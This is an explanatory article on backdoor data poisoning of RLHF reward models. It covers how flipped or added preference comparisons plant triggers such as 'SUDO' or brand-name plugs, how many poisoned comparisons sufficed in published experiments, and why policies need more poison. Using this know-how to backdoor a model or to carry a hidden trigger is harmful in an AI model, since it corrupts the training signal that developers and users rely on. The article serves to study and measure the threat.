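# How many poisoned comparisons it takes to backdoor a reward model

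## Reward models, triggers and ways of counting poison

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good people would find the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmless reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. The developers collect many such choices, train the reward model to predict them, and then train the chatbot, called the policy in this step, to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

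Collecting the choices is expensive, so developers commonly use public datasets, as *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes. Others hire annotators or gather feedback from users. In each case, an outsider can slip in their own choices, which is called data poisoning. The poisoning discussed here plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, usually an odd word or string.

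How much a developer should worry depends on how much poison the attacker needs. One dishonest annotator might manage a few hundred poisoned comparisons, but tens of thousands would be much harder. Collecting more honest data is a defence if the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset, but it helps very little if that amount stays constant.

### How a reward model learns from choices

One training item is a comparison: a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The label is only a choice, with no score attached, so training needs a bridge from choices to scores. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

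$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(p, \text{chosen}) - r(p, \text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score and *p* is the prompt. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns a probability of about 82% to the annotator's choice. Equal scores would give 50%.

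Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means lowering a loss, which for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, \text{chosen}) - r(p, \text{rejected})\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the comparison above has a loss of 0.20. If the label is swapped, so that the answer scoring 0.5 becomes the chosen one, the gap becomes −1.5, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The slope of the loss is also about four and a half times as steep, so the swapped comparison pushes the scores much harder than the correctly labelled one would. Its high loss makes it stand out, at least until the model has learned to fit it.

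The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes neither. This limits how a backdoor can work.

### A backdoor as a reversed ranking

The standard definition comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, whose attack used the trigger word "SUDO". A backdoored reward model satisfies two inequalities at once:

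$$r(p, \text{better}) > r(p, \text{worse})$$

$$r(p + \text{trigger}, \text{better}) < r(p + \text{trigger}, \text{worse})$$

The "better" answer in a comparison is the one an honest person would choose. In a poisoned comparison, the attacker has made the worse answer the chosen one.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a harmless example in which the prompt asks which US state produces the most peaches. Without the trigger, the reward model ranks the answer California above Georgia. With "SUDO" at the end of the prompt, it ranks Georgia higher. The paper's formal definition also requires the human ranking to be the same in both cases. Adding "SUDO" does not change which answer is better, so the reversal is a fault. A reversal would be correct behaviour if the extra words changed what a good answer was.

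A trigger in the prompt can't work by adding points, because only score gaps count and both answers follow the same prompt, so both would get the same bonus and it would cancel. The reward model instead has to learn that when the trigger is present, whatever normally earns points should lose them. A trigger inside one of the answers should in theory be easier to learn, since a flat bonus for the trigger word can lift a bad answer over a good one. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes an attack of this type that alters 1% of the training samples and relabels the ones with the trigger as human-preferred. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of attack to have the same threshold, even though both are called reward-model backdoors.

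### Altering comparisons and adding them

The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's scenario is an annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as preferable. This annotator would add comparisons to the dataset. Because running a real annotation campaign was too expensive, Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on existing data. They took comparisons from the harmlessness part of a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, appended the trigger to the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. In this simulation, each poisoned comparison replaces a clean one, so the dataset stays the same size.

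Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned comparisons to the dataset and left the original ones unchanged. The new comparisons contain freshly written answers that mention a target, such as Coca-Cola, in a flattering or unflattering way. Their attack has no separate trigger word.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a more restricted attacker, who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but cannot create new pairs. This attacker can't insert "SUDO" anywhere and would have to build a trigger from a feature the prompts already contain.

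### Stating the budget

The simplest measure of an attacker's effort is the poison count, the number of distinct poisoned comparisons in the training set. Most papers instead report the poisoning rate, which is the count divided by the size of the whole training set. Rando and Tramèr used between 212 and 4,253 poisoned comparisons. The larger count was 10% of the training set, so the whole set had about 42,500 comparisons and the smaller count was 0.5% of it. (One line of the paper misprints this as 0.05%.) In a dataset of 425,000, the same 212 comparisons would take the attacker the same effort, but the rate would be 0.05%.

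Rates also depend on what the researchers divide by. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, report that poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal, or 90 examples, was enough to backdoor a chatbot during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The full training set held 24,500 examples, so by the definition above the rate was under 0.4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues divide by the size of the dataset before the attack, and so report 4.6% for 2,000 comparisons added to 44,000. As a share of the enlarged dataset, the rate is closer to 4.3%, and the gap between the two measures widens as the rate rises. The same rate can also correspond to different counts within one paper. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 1% means 100 poisoned samples on one task, 133 on another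 and 200 on a third.

Training may also pass over the data more than once, so poison can be counted in exposures, the number of poisoned examples multiplied by the number of passes. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tune most of their language models for ten passes, so 500 poisoned examples amount to 5,000 exposures in those models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tune for one pass, so 500 poisoned examples amount to 500 exposures. Exposures are not a perfect substitute for the count either, since a model may learn less from seeing one example ten times than from seeing ten different ones.

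### Measuring success

The most direct test of a poisoned reward model is its triggered accuracy. Researchers append the trigger to every prompt in a test set and count how often the better answer still gets the higher score. Lower is better for the attacker. At 50% the model ranks answers no better than chance, and below 50% it prefers the worse answer more often than the better one. A trigger that reversed every ranking would still leave some correct, because it would also reverse the mistakes the model makes without the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model was right on about 73% of test pairs, so reversing all its rankings would give a triggered accuracy of about 27%.

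Accuracy doesn't show how decisive a ranking is. A worse answer counts as one error whether it wins by 0.1 points, which is nearly a tie (a 52% preference), or by 3 points (a 95% preference). The score margin is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's, so a strongly negative margin with the trigger present means the ranking is decisively reversed. Policy training uses the scores themselves, so two reward models with the same triggered accuracy could affect a policy to quite different degrees.

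The common measure for the policy is the attack success rate, which *Pick Your Poison* (2026) defines as the fraction of held-out triggered inputs on which the model produces the target behaviour. The rate depends on what counts as that behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues inspected answers to harmful requests and marked each as complying or not, and under their rules "I'm here to help with that request" counts as compliance, as does a detailed set of instructions. They therefore also scored the answers with a separate, unpoisoned reward model, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers, and compared the averages with and without the trigger. Rando and Tramèr also judged their policies by scores from an unpoisoned reward model, and deleted the trigger from the prompt before scoring so that any difference had to come from the answers.

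A threshold is the smallest count or rate at which some measure reaches some level, and it is meaningless unless both are named. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the reward model already ranked the worse answer higher on most triggered test pairs when 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned. The backdoor emerged in the policy, the chatbot that learned from the reward model, only at 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The dataset and trigger were the same, but the thresholds differ by a factor of ten because they describe different models. We could therefore learn very little about which attack is stronger from comparing the 0.5% in this paper with a policy threshold in another.

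*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if each estimate is valid. For example, nobody would call a new medical treatment superior because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. The paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a finished model's safety training, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning experiments. Also, an experiment that succeeds at the lowest dose of poison tested gives only an upper limit for the threshold.

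### Why one dataset size is not enough

Suppose 212 poisoned comparisons are exactly enough to backdoor a reward model trained on 42,500 comparisons. How many a larger dataset would require depends on whether the number of poisoned comparisons or their share of the dataset determines if the attack succeeds.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Poison needed if the number matters | Poison needed if the share matters |
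|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 212 | 212 |
| 425,000 | 212 | 2,120 |
| 4,250,000 | 212 | 21,200 |

Both ideas are plausible. Honest comparisons hardly ever contain a word like "SUDO", so they offer no direct evidence against what the poison teaches, and adding more of them might change nothing. But every honest comparison also pushes the model towards ranking answers normally, and enough of them could outweigh a rare exception. The requirement could also grow at a rate between these two. If it grew with the square root of the dataset's size, the figure in the second row would be about 670.

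The two hypotheses predict the same result in the first row. An experiment that keeps the dataset at 42,500 comparisons and raises the poison from 0.5% to 10% also raises the count from 212 to about 4,250. Because the dataset size is fixed, rate and count rise in proportion, so the experiment can't show which one matters. More doses, more random seeds or a bigger test set would not fix this. Rando and Tramèr's reward-model results come from a sweep of this kind.

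An attacker who alters existing comparisons also reduces the number of clean ones. This hardly matters at rates of a few percent, but it can matter a lot at high rates. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 30,000 lists of numbers. Some of the lists came from a model told to answer in German, and the prompts for those lists included the name Michael as a trigger. The share of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael rose to 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell back to zero when all of it was. Clarke and colleagues also found that the same poisoned fraction could produce a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one. This was supervised fine-tuning with very indirect poison, so a reward model's curve may look nothing like this one, but the results suggest that a poisoning rate alone doesn't fully describe an attack.

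Varying the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data independently separates the effect of the poison count from that of the poison rate. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues combined several amounts of clean data with several poison counts and ran each combination five times, so they could compare different rates at the same count. A similar experiment on reward models would train on, say, 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 comparisons, with the same few poison counts at each size.

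## An experiment with 212 flipped comparisons

Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiment gives the clearest numbers on how triggered accuracy changes with the poisoning rate. They were not the first to backdoor a reward model. Earlier that year, *BadGPT* (2023) described an attacker who plants a backdoor in a reward model by manipulating preference data, then offers the model to other developers. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* tried a trigger word and a fixed trigger sentence on reward models with several architectures. Rando and Tramèr added a comparison across poisoning rates, training the same kind of reward model at six rates and testing each one in the same way.

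### Building the reward models

Each comparison in Anthropic's harmlessness data comes from one person, who wrote the prompt and picked the less harmful of two answers. Rando and Tramèr poisoned a random selection of these comparisons by adding the trigger "SUDO" and swapping the labels. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2, Meta's open-weight language model, to imitate the chosen answers, including those in the poisoned comparisons. To turn the fine-tuned model into a reward model, they added a final layer that outputs a single number and trained it on the comparisons. Each reward model ranked the answers in about 2,200 test comparisons, with and without the trigger.

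The swap is made regardless of what the answers say. Sanderson and colleagues used the same data with a different trigger, and in one of their examples the prompt asks why so many people won't take the COVID-19 vaccine. The annotator preferred an answer that mentions fears of side effects over one that declines to speculate because the vaccines are tested and safe. After the swap, the second answer is the chosen one, and hardly anyone would call it harmful. So the poison trains the model to reverse the annotator's preference when the trigger is present, which often, but not always, means preferring the more harmful answer.

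Pairs like this also make the annotators' choices hard to predict. The unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model agreed with them on only 73.1% of the test pairs, yet Rando and Tramèr describe that accuracy as very strong and on par with the best results on this dataset.

### What each dose did

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models (a 13-billion-parameter version behaved similarly). The paper gives the poison count for the lowest and highest rates, and the other counts are the rate multiplied by about 42,500. The last column is calculated from the table, as explained below.

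| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Triggered accuracy | Share of a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 66% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 67% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 75% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 92% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 97% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 99% |

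The first row is the control. Adding "SUDO" to the prompts makes almost no difference to a model trained without poisoned comparisons.

With 212 poisoned comparisons, the model gets about 935 of the 2,200 triggered pairs right, or 42.5%. Chance alone could move the figure by about two percentage points either way on a test set of this size, so the result is clearly below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The paper's introduction instead gives a fall from 75% to 44% for the same number of poisoned comparisons, which matches the average of the two model sizes.

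Accuracy without the trigger stays near 74% at every poisoning level. The poisoned models score slightly higher than the clean one, though the differences are small enough to be noise. A developer who checked only ordinary test accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor, even with a tenth of the training data poisoned.

### How close this comes to a full reversal

A full reversal of this model would lower its accuracy from 73.3% to 100 − 73.3 = 26.7%, so the largest possible drop is 46.6 points. The smallest dose lowered triggered accuracy to 42.5%, a drop of 30.8 points, or about 66% of the maximum. At 5% the drop was 45.1 points, or about 97%. Using each poisoned model's own accuracy without the trigger as the baseline changes these figures to 65% and 95%, so the choice of baseline matters little.

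The first 212 comparisons lowered the accuracy by 30.8 points, and the next 4,000 or so lowered it by only 15.3 more. Rando and Tramèr describe this as diminishing returns above 5%. This is partly because the accuracy at 5% is already within two points of the floor, so doubling the poison can't lower it much further, however much it changes the scores.

The last column of the table also isn't the share of rankings that the trigger flips, because accuracy falls when a correct ranking becomes wrong but rises when a wrong ranking becomes correct. We can separate the two effects for the 10% model, which Rando and Tramèr released and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* later tested on 2,312 harmlessness pairs. Without the trigger, the model ranked 73.9% of these pairs correctly, and "SUDO" flipped 92.5% of those correct rankings. The rest contribute about 5.5 points of accuracy, so to reach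 the 27.2% in the table, the trigger must also have corrected about 83% of the model's mistakes. This estimate is approximate because it combines two slightly different test sets. Overall, the trigger flips around nine rankings in ten, and accuracy is still close to the floor because some of the model's mistakes stay mistakes.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested the 10% model on pairs of true and false answers to factual questions. The trigger flipped 96.9% of the rankings that had been correct, although the model's training comparisons were all about harmlessness. The model seems to have learned a general rule to reverse its judgement, as one might expect from poison that swaps labels regardless of content. This test used only the model trained with 4,253 flipped comparisons, so it is unknown whether 212 would teach such a general rule.

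### What the score margins add

Accuracy ignores the size of a score margin, so much of the drop in accuracy caused by a trigger could come from pairs whose two answers scored almost the same without it, where a small change in score is enough to reverse the order. To check this, Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair's score margin without the trigger against its margin with the trigger.

For the unpoisoned model, the two margins rise together, so a pair that it ranks confidently without "SUDO" gets an equally confident ranking with it. As the dose increases, the correlation becomes negative, then more strongly negative. The harmful answer starts to win even in pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the harmless one, a change that mostly doesn't show up in the accuracy figures.

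Rando and Tramèr normalised both axes of the plots, so the plots don't show how many points of reward the trigger adds. But the direction of the effect may help explain why the chatbot needs about ten times as much poison as the reward model, since a harmful answer that scores only slightly higher than a harmless one gives the chatbot little to learn from.

### Where the measurement stops

The smallest dose, 212 comparisons, made the model wrong on most triggered pairs. If that counts as success, the threshold is at most 212, and the experiment gives no lower limit. If success means 90% of a full reversal, the threshold is between about 1,280 and 1,700 comparisons.

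We can only guess what happens between zero and 212 comparisons. A straight line between the first two rows of the table would cross 50% at about 160 comparisons. The crossing would come earlier if returns diminish from the first comparison, and later if the trigger has no effect until the model has been trained on some minimum number of examples. The misprinted rate of 0.05% would mean only 21 comparisons, but Rando and Tramèr used ten times as many, so it is not evidence about this range.

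The shape of the rest of the curve is also a little uncertain, because the table gives one accuracy for each dose, with no spread across repeated training runs. Doubling the poison from 212 to 425 comparisons changed almost nothing, but going from 3% to 4% lowered the accuracy by nearly eight points. The larger model's big drop came earlier, between 1% and 3%. The exact place where either curve bends may not mean much.

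A more serious complication is that the supervised fine-tuning also used the poisoned data, so the language model had already learned to imitate the annotators' rejected answers after "SUDO" before it became a reward model. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity, and that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. But they don't tabulate results by amount of poison for that case, so the 212 figure strictly applies only to a model trained on the poisoned data twice.

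Later results suggest this may matter. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the two stages separately and found that 5% poison in the reward model's data had almost no effect on the final chatbot unless the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. They measured only the chatbot, so the reward model may still have learned the backdoor. They also used different language models and an ordinary sentence as the trigger ("I need an honest answer, no games."). A direct test would repeat the runs in the dose table from a clean starting model and measure triggered accuracy.

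The experiment also differs from a real attack because the answers in Anthropic's dataset came from Anthropic's models. A real annotator would compare answers from the model under attack and could choose prompts to suit that model. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently in that setting.

### The doses in later work

Research since 2023 has mostly used larger doses and measured other outcomes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is about detecting and repairing unstable rankings. Its only backdoored example is the released 10% model, so it includes no reward model trained at a new dose. Sanderson and colleagues trained new reward models on the harmlessness data with 3%, 5% and 10% of the comparisons poisoned, or roughly 1,280 to 4,250 comparisons. They judged the attack by the behaviour of the resulting chatbots and did not report the reward models' triggered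 accuracy.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies triggers made of angry language, but it also uses "SUDO" as a baseline, poisoning 1% and 10% of the same data. Most of its experiments train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Some include a separate reward model, but those results are also for the chatbot. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) also trains directly on Anthropic's comparisons and poisons 10% of them.

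In these later experiments on Anthropic's data, the smallest share of poisoned comparisons used to train a separate reward model was 1%, or about 425 comparisons in the harmlessness set. Sanderson and colleagues also tested 0.5%, or about 212, but only when they trained the chatbot directly on the comparisons. None of these papers reports a result for fewer than 212.

A related attack targets language models that grade other models' answers. In *BadJudge* (2025), a single-token trigger in 1% of a grader's training data tripled the score that the attacker's model received. At 10%, a backdoored toxicity filter classified toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time. These graders do a similar job to a reward model, but their training differs too much for the 1% to be comparable to the 0.5% in the table above.

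Attacks without a trigger have succeeded at lower poisoning rates. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) considers an attacker who flips labels to promote or demote one outcome, such as a product in a recommendation system. In the most extreme case, flipping 0.3% of the data succeeded every time. That attacker chooses which labels to flip with the target in mind, and only has to change how the model scores that target. Reversing the ranking of any pair whenever a trigger appears is a much broader change, so the 0.3% result is little evidence of how many fewer than 212 flips could still create a backdoor.

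*SAFER* (2025) is closer in its aim. It flips between 0.5% and 5% of a reward model's labels, again with no trigger, to damage the model's judgement of safety. With one of the label-selection methods it compares, the model's safety score was still 89.9 at 0.5% and fell to 77.7 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr's model, by contrast, is wrong on most triggered pairs at 0.5%. The data and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. A plausible reason is that, without a trigger, the flipped labels are contradicted by a great many correctly labelled comparisons of the same kind.

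## Added comparisons in a small and a large dataset

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two datasets, one eight times as large as the other, whereas Rando and Tramèr used only one. The larger dataset received less than twice as many poisoned comparisons, yet the reward models trained on it had about the same preference for the attacker's answers as those trained on the smaller one. This is some evidence that the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share of the dataset, though it is weaker than it first appears.

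### A bonus for a brand name

The attacker wants the chatbot to mention a target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a flattering or an unflattering way. Mentioning the target in the answer earns a high score whatever the prompt is about, with no artificial trigger string. The reward model can learn to add a fixed bonus for the mention without reversing how it ranks answers, so the poison counts below are not a second estimate of the threshold for "SUDO".

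Baumgärtner and colleagues had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite answers from the datasets to include the target. In a conversation about wrinkles, the rewritten answer keeps the advice to protect the skin early, then adds "just like Coca Cola has been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years!" They discarded rewrites that omitted the target or exceeded 1.5 times the original length.

Below, a *planted* answer mentions the target in the sentiment the attacker wants, and a *contrast* answer mentions it in the opposite sentiment. The attacker combines these with the dataset's own rejected answers to make three kinds of comparison:

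| Marked as chosen | Marked as rejected | Added to HH-RLHF | Added to SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer | Original rejected answer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Planted answer | Contrast answer | 500 | 750 |
| Original rejected answer | Contrast answer | 500 | 750 |
| **Total** | | **2,000** | **3,500** |

The pairs in the first row reward any mention of the target. Those in the second row train the reward model to score sentiment, since both answers mention the target. Those in the third row rank a mention in the wrong sentiment below no mention, even when the answer without a mention is one that people had rejected. Some of the poisoned pairs therefore work against a simple bonus for the name.

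### Results in the two datasets

Baumgärtner and colleagues took comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset whose harmlessness part Rando and Tramèr used. Crowdworkers made the helpfulness comparisons by chatting with a model and choosing the more helpful of its responses, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, pairs comments from Reddit. According to Stanford's 2023 description, a comment counts as preferred if it got a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post, because the earlier comment had more time to collect votes.

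The training sets held 43,835 comparisons from HH-RLHF and 348,718 from SHP. The added poisoned comparisons equaled 4.6% of the original HH-RLHF data and 1.0% of the original SHP data. With batches of 32 comparisons, an average HH-RLHF batch contained one or two poisoned comparisons, while SHP had only about one for every three batches. Each reward model made one pass over its data, so it trained on each poisoned comparison once.

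Six targets and two sentiments gave twelve poisoned reward models per dataset. Each started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5 language model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the first answer named got the higher score, averaged over targets and sentiments.

| Test | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chosen over original rejected | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
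| Planted over original chosen | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| Planted over contrast | 49.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| Original chosen over contrast | 77.8% | 78.7% | 35.3% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on clean comparisons barely changes, as with "SUDO". The second row is the main measure of success. The reward models learned to rank the planted answer above the original chosen one nearly nine times out of ten, even though both kinds of answer were labeled as chosen in training and no added comparison paired the two.

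A learned preference for longer answers can't explain why the poisoned models favour planted answers over contrast answers 91.9% of the time. In HH-RLHF, always picking the longer answer would favour the planted answer in only 47.4% of those pairs. The same rule would favour the planted answer over the original chosen one in 76.8% of pairs, because adding a plug for Coca-Cola tends to make a short answer longer.

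The bonus does spread beyond the target, though. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target in the planted answers with something similar, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell. The poisoned reward models preferred these answers to the original chosen ones 63.8% of the time in HH-RLHF and 75.4% in SHP. Both figures are well below those for the targets themselves, so the paper is right to conclude that the reward models are sensitive to the target. But the clean HH-RLHF model preferred answers with the original targets only 22.2% of the time. Unless it preferred answers with the substitutes much more often, the poisoning also taught the model to favor mentions of similar entities.

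### Why similar endpoints are weak evidence

The poisoning rate is 4.6 times as high in HH-RLHF as in SHP, but SHP has 1.75 times as many poisoned comparisons. The final preferences for planted answers over the original chosen ones differ by at most two percentage points between the datasets. If only the poisoning rate mattered, the attack on SHP should be weaker, unless a rate of 1% already brings the effect close to its maximum. The result is therefore consistent with the count mattering most, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors planted during pretraining.

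However, the starting points were very different. The clean SHP model already preferred the planted answer in 64.7% of pairs, so poisoning raised the figure by only 25.1 points, compared with 65.6 points in HH-RLHF. SHP had less room to rise, which explains part of the difference. But the HH-RLHF attack, which used fewer poisoned comparisons at a higher rate, also achieved more of the possible rise, 84% compared with 71% in SHP.

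The overall averages also combine two differences that partly cancel out. The final preference for flattering mentions was higher in HH-RLHF (95.2% against 91.2%), while the preference for unflattering ones was higher in SHP (88.5% against 80.4%). Individual targets vary even more. In HH-RLHF, the poisoned model preferred unflattering mentions of Planned Parenthood 91.9% of the time, but those of Coca-Cola only 71.4%. Little can therefore be concluded from the two-point difference between the overall averages.

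SHP has eight times as many training comparisons as HH-RLHF, but fewer prompts. It makes many comparisons out of the comments on each post, so its 348,718 training comparisons cover only 38,984 prompts. The same comment can appear in several comparisons, and Stanford warns that models easily overfit for this reason. SHP does dilute the poison in each batch, but it may not contain eight times as much independent evidence about what people like.

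The datasets also differ in their mix of poisoned comparisons. In HH-RLHF, two comparisons reward any mention of the target for each one that penalises a mention in the wrong sentiment. In SHP, the ratio is about 2.7 to one, which should make it easier for the reward model to learn to favour any mention of the target.

### Halving the poison and changing the mixture

Experiments in the paper's appendix avoid the last problem. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained additional reward models with less poison, using the same two-to-one mixture in both datasets, and others with only the comparisons that reward any mention. One SHP attack used the same number of poisoned comparisons, in the same mixture, as the main HH-RLHF attack.

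| Dataset and poison | Rate | Planted over original chosen | Planted over contrast | Original chosen over contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 1,000 mixed | 2.3% | 86.2% | 57.5% | 20.6% |
| HH-RLHF, 2,000 mixed (main attack) | 4.6% | 87.8% | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| SHP, 2,000 mixed | 0.6% | 78.7% | 83.8% | 61.0% |
| SHP, 3,500 mixed (main attack) | 1.0% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 1,000 rewarding any mention | 2.3% | 99.6% | 61.5% | 0.6% |
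| SHP, 2,000 rewarding any mention | 0.6% | 98.1% | 55.9% | 2.0% |

With 2,000 added comparisons in the same mixture, the preference for planted answers over the original chosen ones is 87.8% in HH-RLHF and 78.7% in SHP. If only the number of added comparisons mattered, these figures would be equal, apart from differences between the datasets. The gap is about ten points for flattering mentions, which is much larger than the variation between targets, and about eight points for unflattering mentions, which is within that variation.

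The two datasets can be compared at a fixed success level of 82.8%, roughly the preference that a reward model needed before the attack on the policy worked. In HH-RLHF, 1,000 poisoned comparisons were enough on average to reach it. In SHP, 2,000 were too few and 3,500 were enough. SHP, the larger dataset, therefore needed at least twice as many, which counts against the threshold being a constant number. But the results don't establish that it is a constant share of the dataset either. If only the share mattered, the SHP results would put the threshold in HH-RLHF at roughly 250 to 440 comparisons, and Baumgärtner and colleagues tested nothing below 1,000.

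The sentiment results fit the count account better. In HH-RLHF, 1,000 mixed comparisons taught the reward model to favour mentions but had little effect on which sentiment it preferred. When the attacker wanted unflattering mentions, the model scored them above flattering ones 34.7% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the clean model. In SHP, 2,000 comparisons at a quarter of the poisoning rate raised the preference for the wanted sentiment by about 34 points, whether that was flattering or unflattering. If only the share mattered, the effect should have been larger in HH-RLHF. But SHP's Reddit comments are longer than HH-RLHF answers, so they may have given the model more sentiment to learn from.

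The mixture of poisoned comparisons mattered more than the total number. In HH-RLHF, 1,000 comparisons that reward any mention made the reward model prefer planted answers to the original chosen ones 99.6% of the time. Adding another 1,000 that teach the sentiment lowered this to 87.8%. But without the added comparisons, the model also preferred mentions with the unwanted sentiment to the original chosen answers more than 99% of the time. An advertiser who wants mentions of any kind could therefore use fewer poisoned comparisons than one who wants only praise.

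### How hard the honest data push back

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, give a theoretical reason why the count might have to grow with the dataset. They study an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset to make the policy behave in a chosen way. The reward model in their analysis is simple, with a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. If *w* stands for the weights the attacker wants, one attack that works uses

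$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\left| w \cdot \nabla L_{\text{existing}}(w) \right|}{0.28} \right\rceil$$

added comparisons. The gradient ∇*L* measures how strongly the existing data would push the weights away from *w* during training. The 0.28 is the most that one added comparison can push back along *w*, so the attacker adds enough of them to balance the two sides. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so a dataset eight times as large can push about eight times as hard. Nika and colleagues' upper bound on the number needed accordingly grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

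An upper bound shows how many comparisons are enough, and a better attack might need fewer. How strongly the existing comparisons counteract a backdoor also depends on what they contain. They hardly counteract one triggered by "SUDO", a word they almost never contain. They may have more effect against a plug for Coca-Cola in an answer about wrinkles, because people who want helpful answers tend to reject irrelevant ones. The clean HH-RLHF model gave planted answers low scores, which fits this explanation. The SHP results fit it less well, since the clean model there already gave planted answers high scores and the attack still needed more comparisons.

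Experiments on supervised fine-tuning suggest that attacks with and without triggers may indeed scale differently. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that, like Baumgärtner and colleagues', makes a model favour a target without using a trigger. The poisoned answers come from a model told to feel positively about the target, but they never mention it. When the target was Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, a poisoned share of 40% in both cases.

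*SilentCall* (2026) reports the opposite for a triggered backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool it shouldn't. That experiment varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. The backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, but every run used the same task and base model.

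## Why the trained policy needs more poison than the reward model

The counts so far are for reward models, but an attacker usually wants to change the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poison to do that. With 212 flipped comparisons, "SUDO" reversed most of the reward model's rankings, but the backdoor didn't appear in the policy until about 2,130 were flipped.

### What the attacker can't label

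Rando and Tramèr trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes the policy more likely to write answers the reward model scores higher than expected, and less likely to write those it scores lower. A penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model it started from.

The attacker's comparisons influence the reward model's scores, but the attacker has no control over what the policy writes. If the policy refuses every harmful request that ends in "SUDO", the reward model never gets a harmful answer to reward, however high a score it would give one. The policy has to write such answers occasionally on its own, and they have to score clearly higher often enough for it to learn to write them regularly.

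The number of times the policy is rewarded for a harmful answer depends directly on the poison count, because Rando and Tramèr reuse the reward model's training prompts for PPO, including the ones that end in "SUDO". One pass over the data contains 212 of these prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and about 2,130 at 5%. Suppose the policy writes one answer per prompt and starts out giving a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in fifty. It then gets rewarded for about four harmful answers at the 0.5% rate and 43 at the 5% rate, while being trained to be harmless on about 40,000 ordinary prompts.

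Rando and Tramèr call the reuse of prompts a crucial assumption. If a developer ran PPO on fresh prompts, the policy would never see "SUDO" at this stage, and more poisoned comparisons in the reward model's data probably wouldn't help the attacker.

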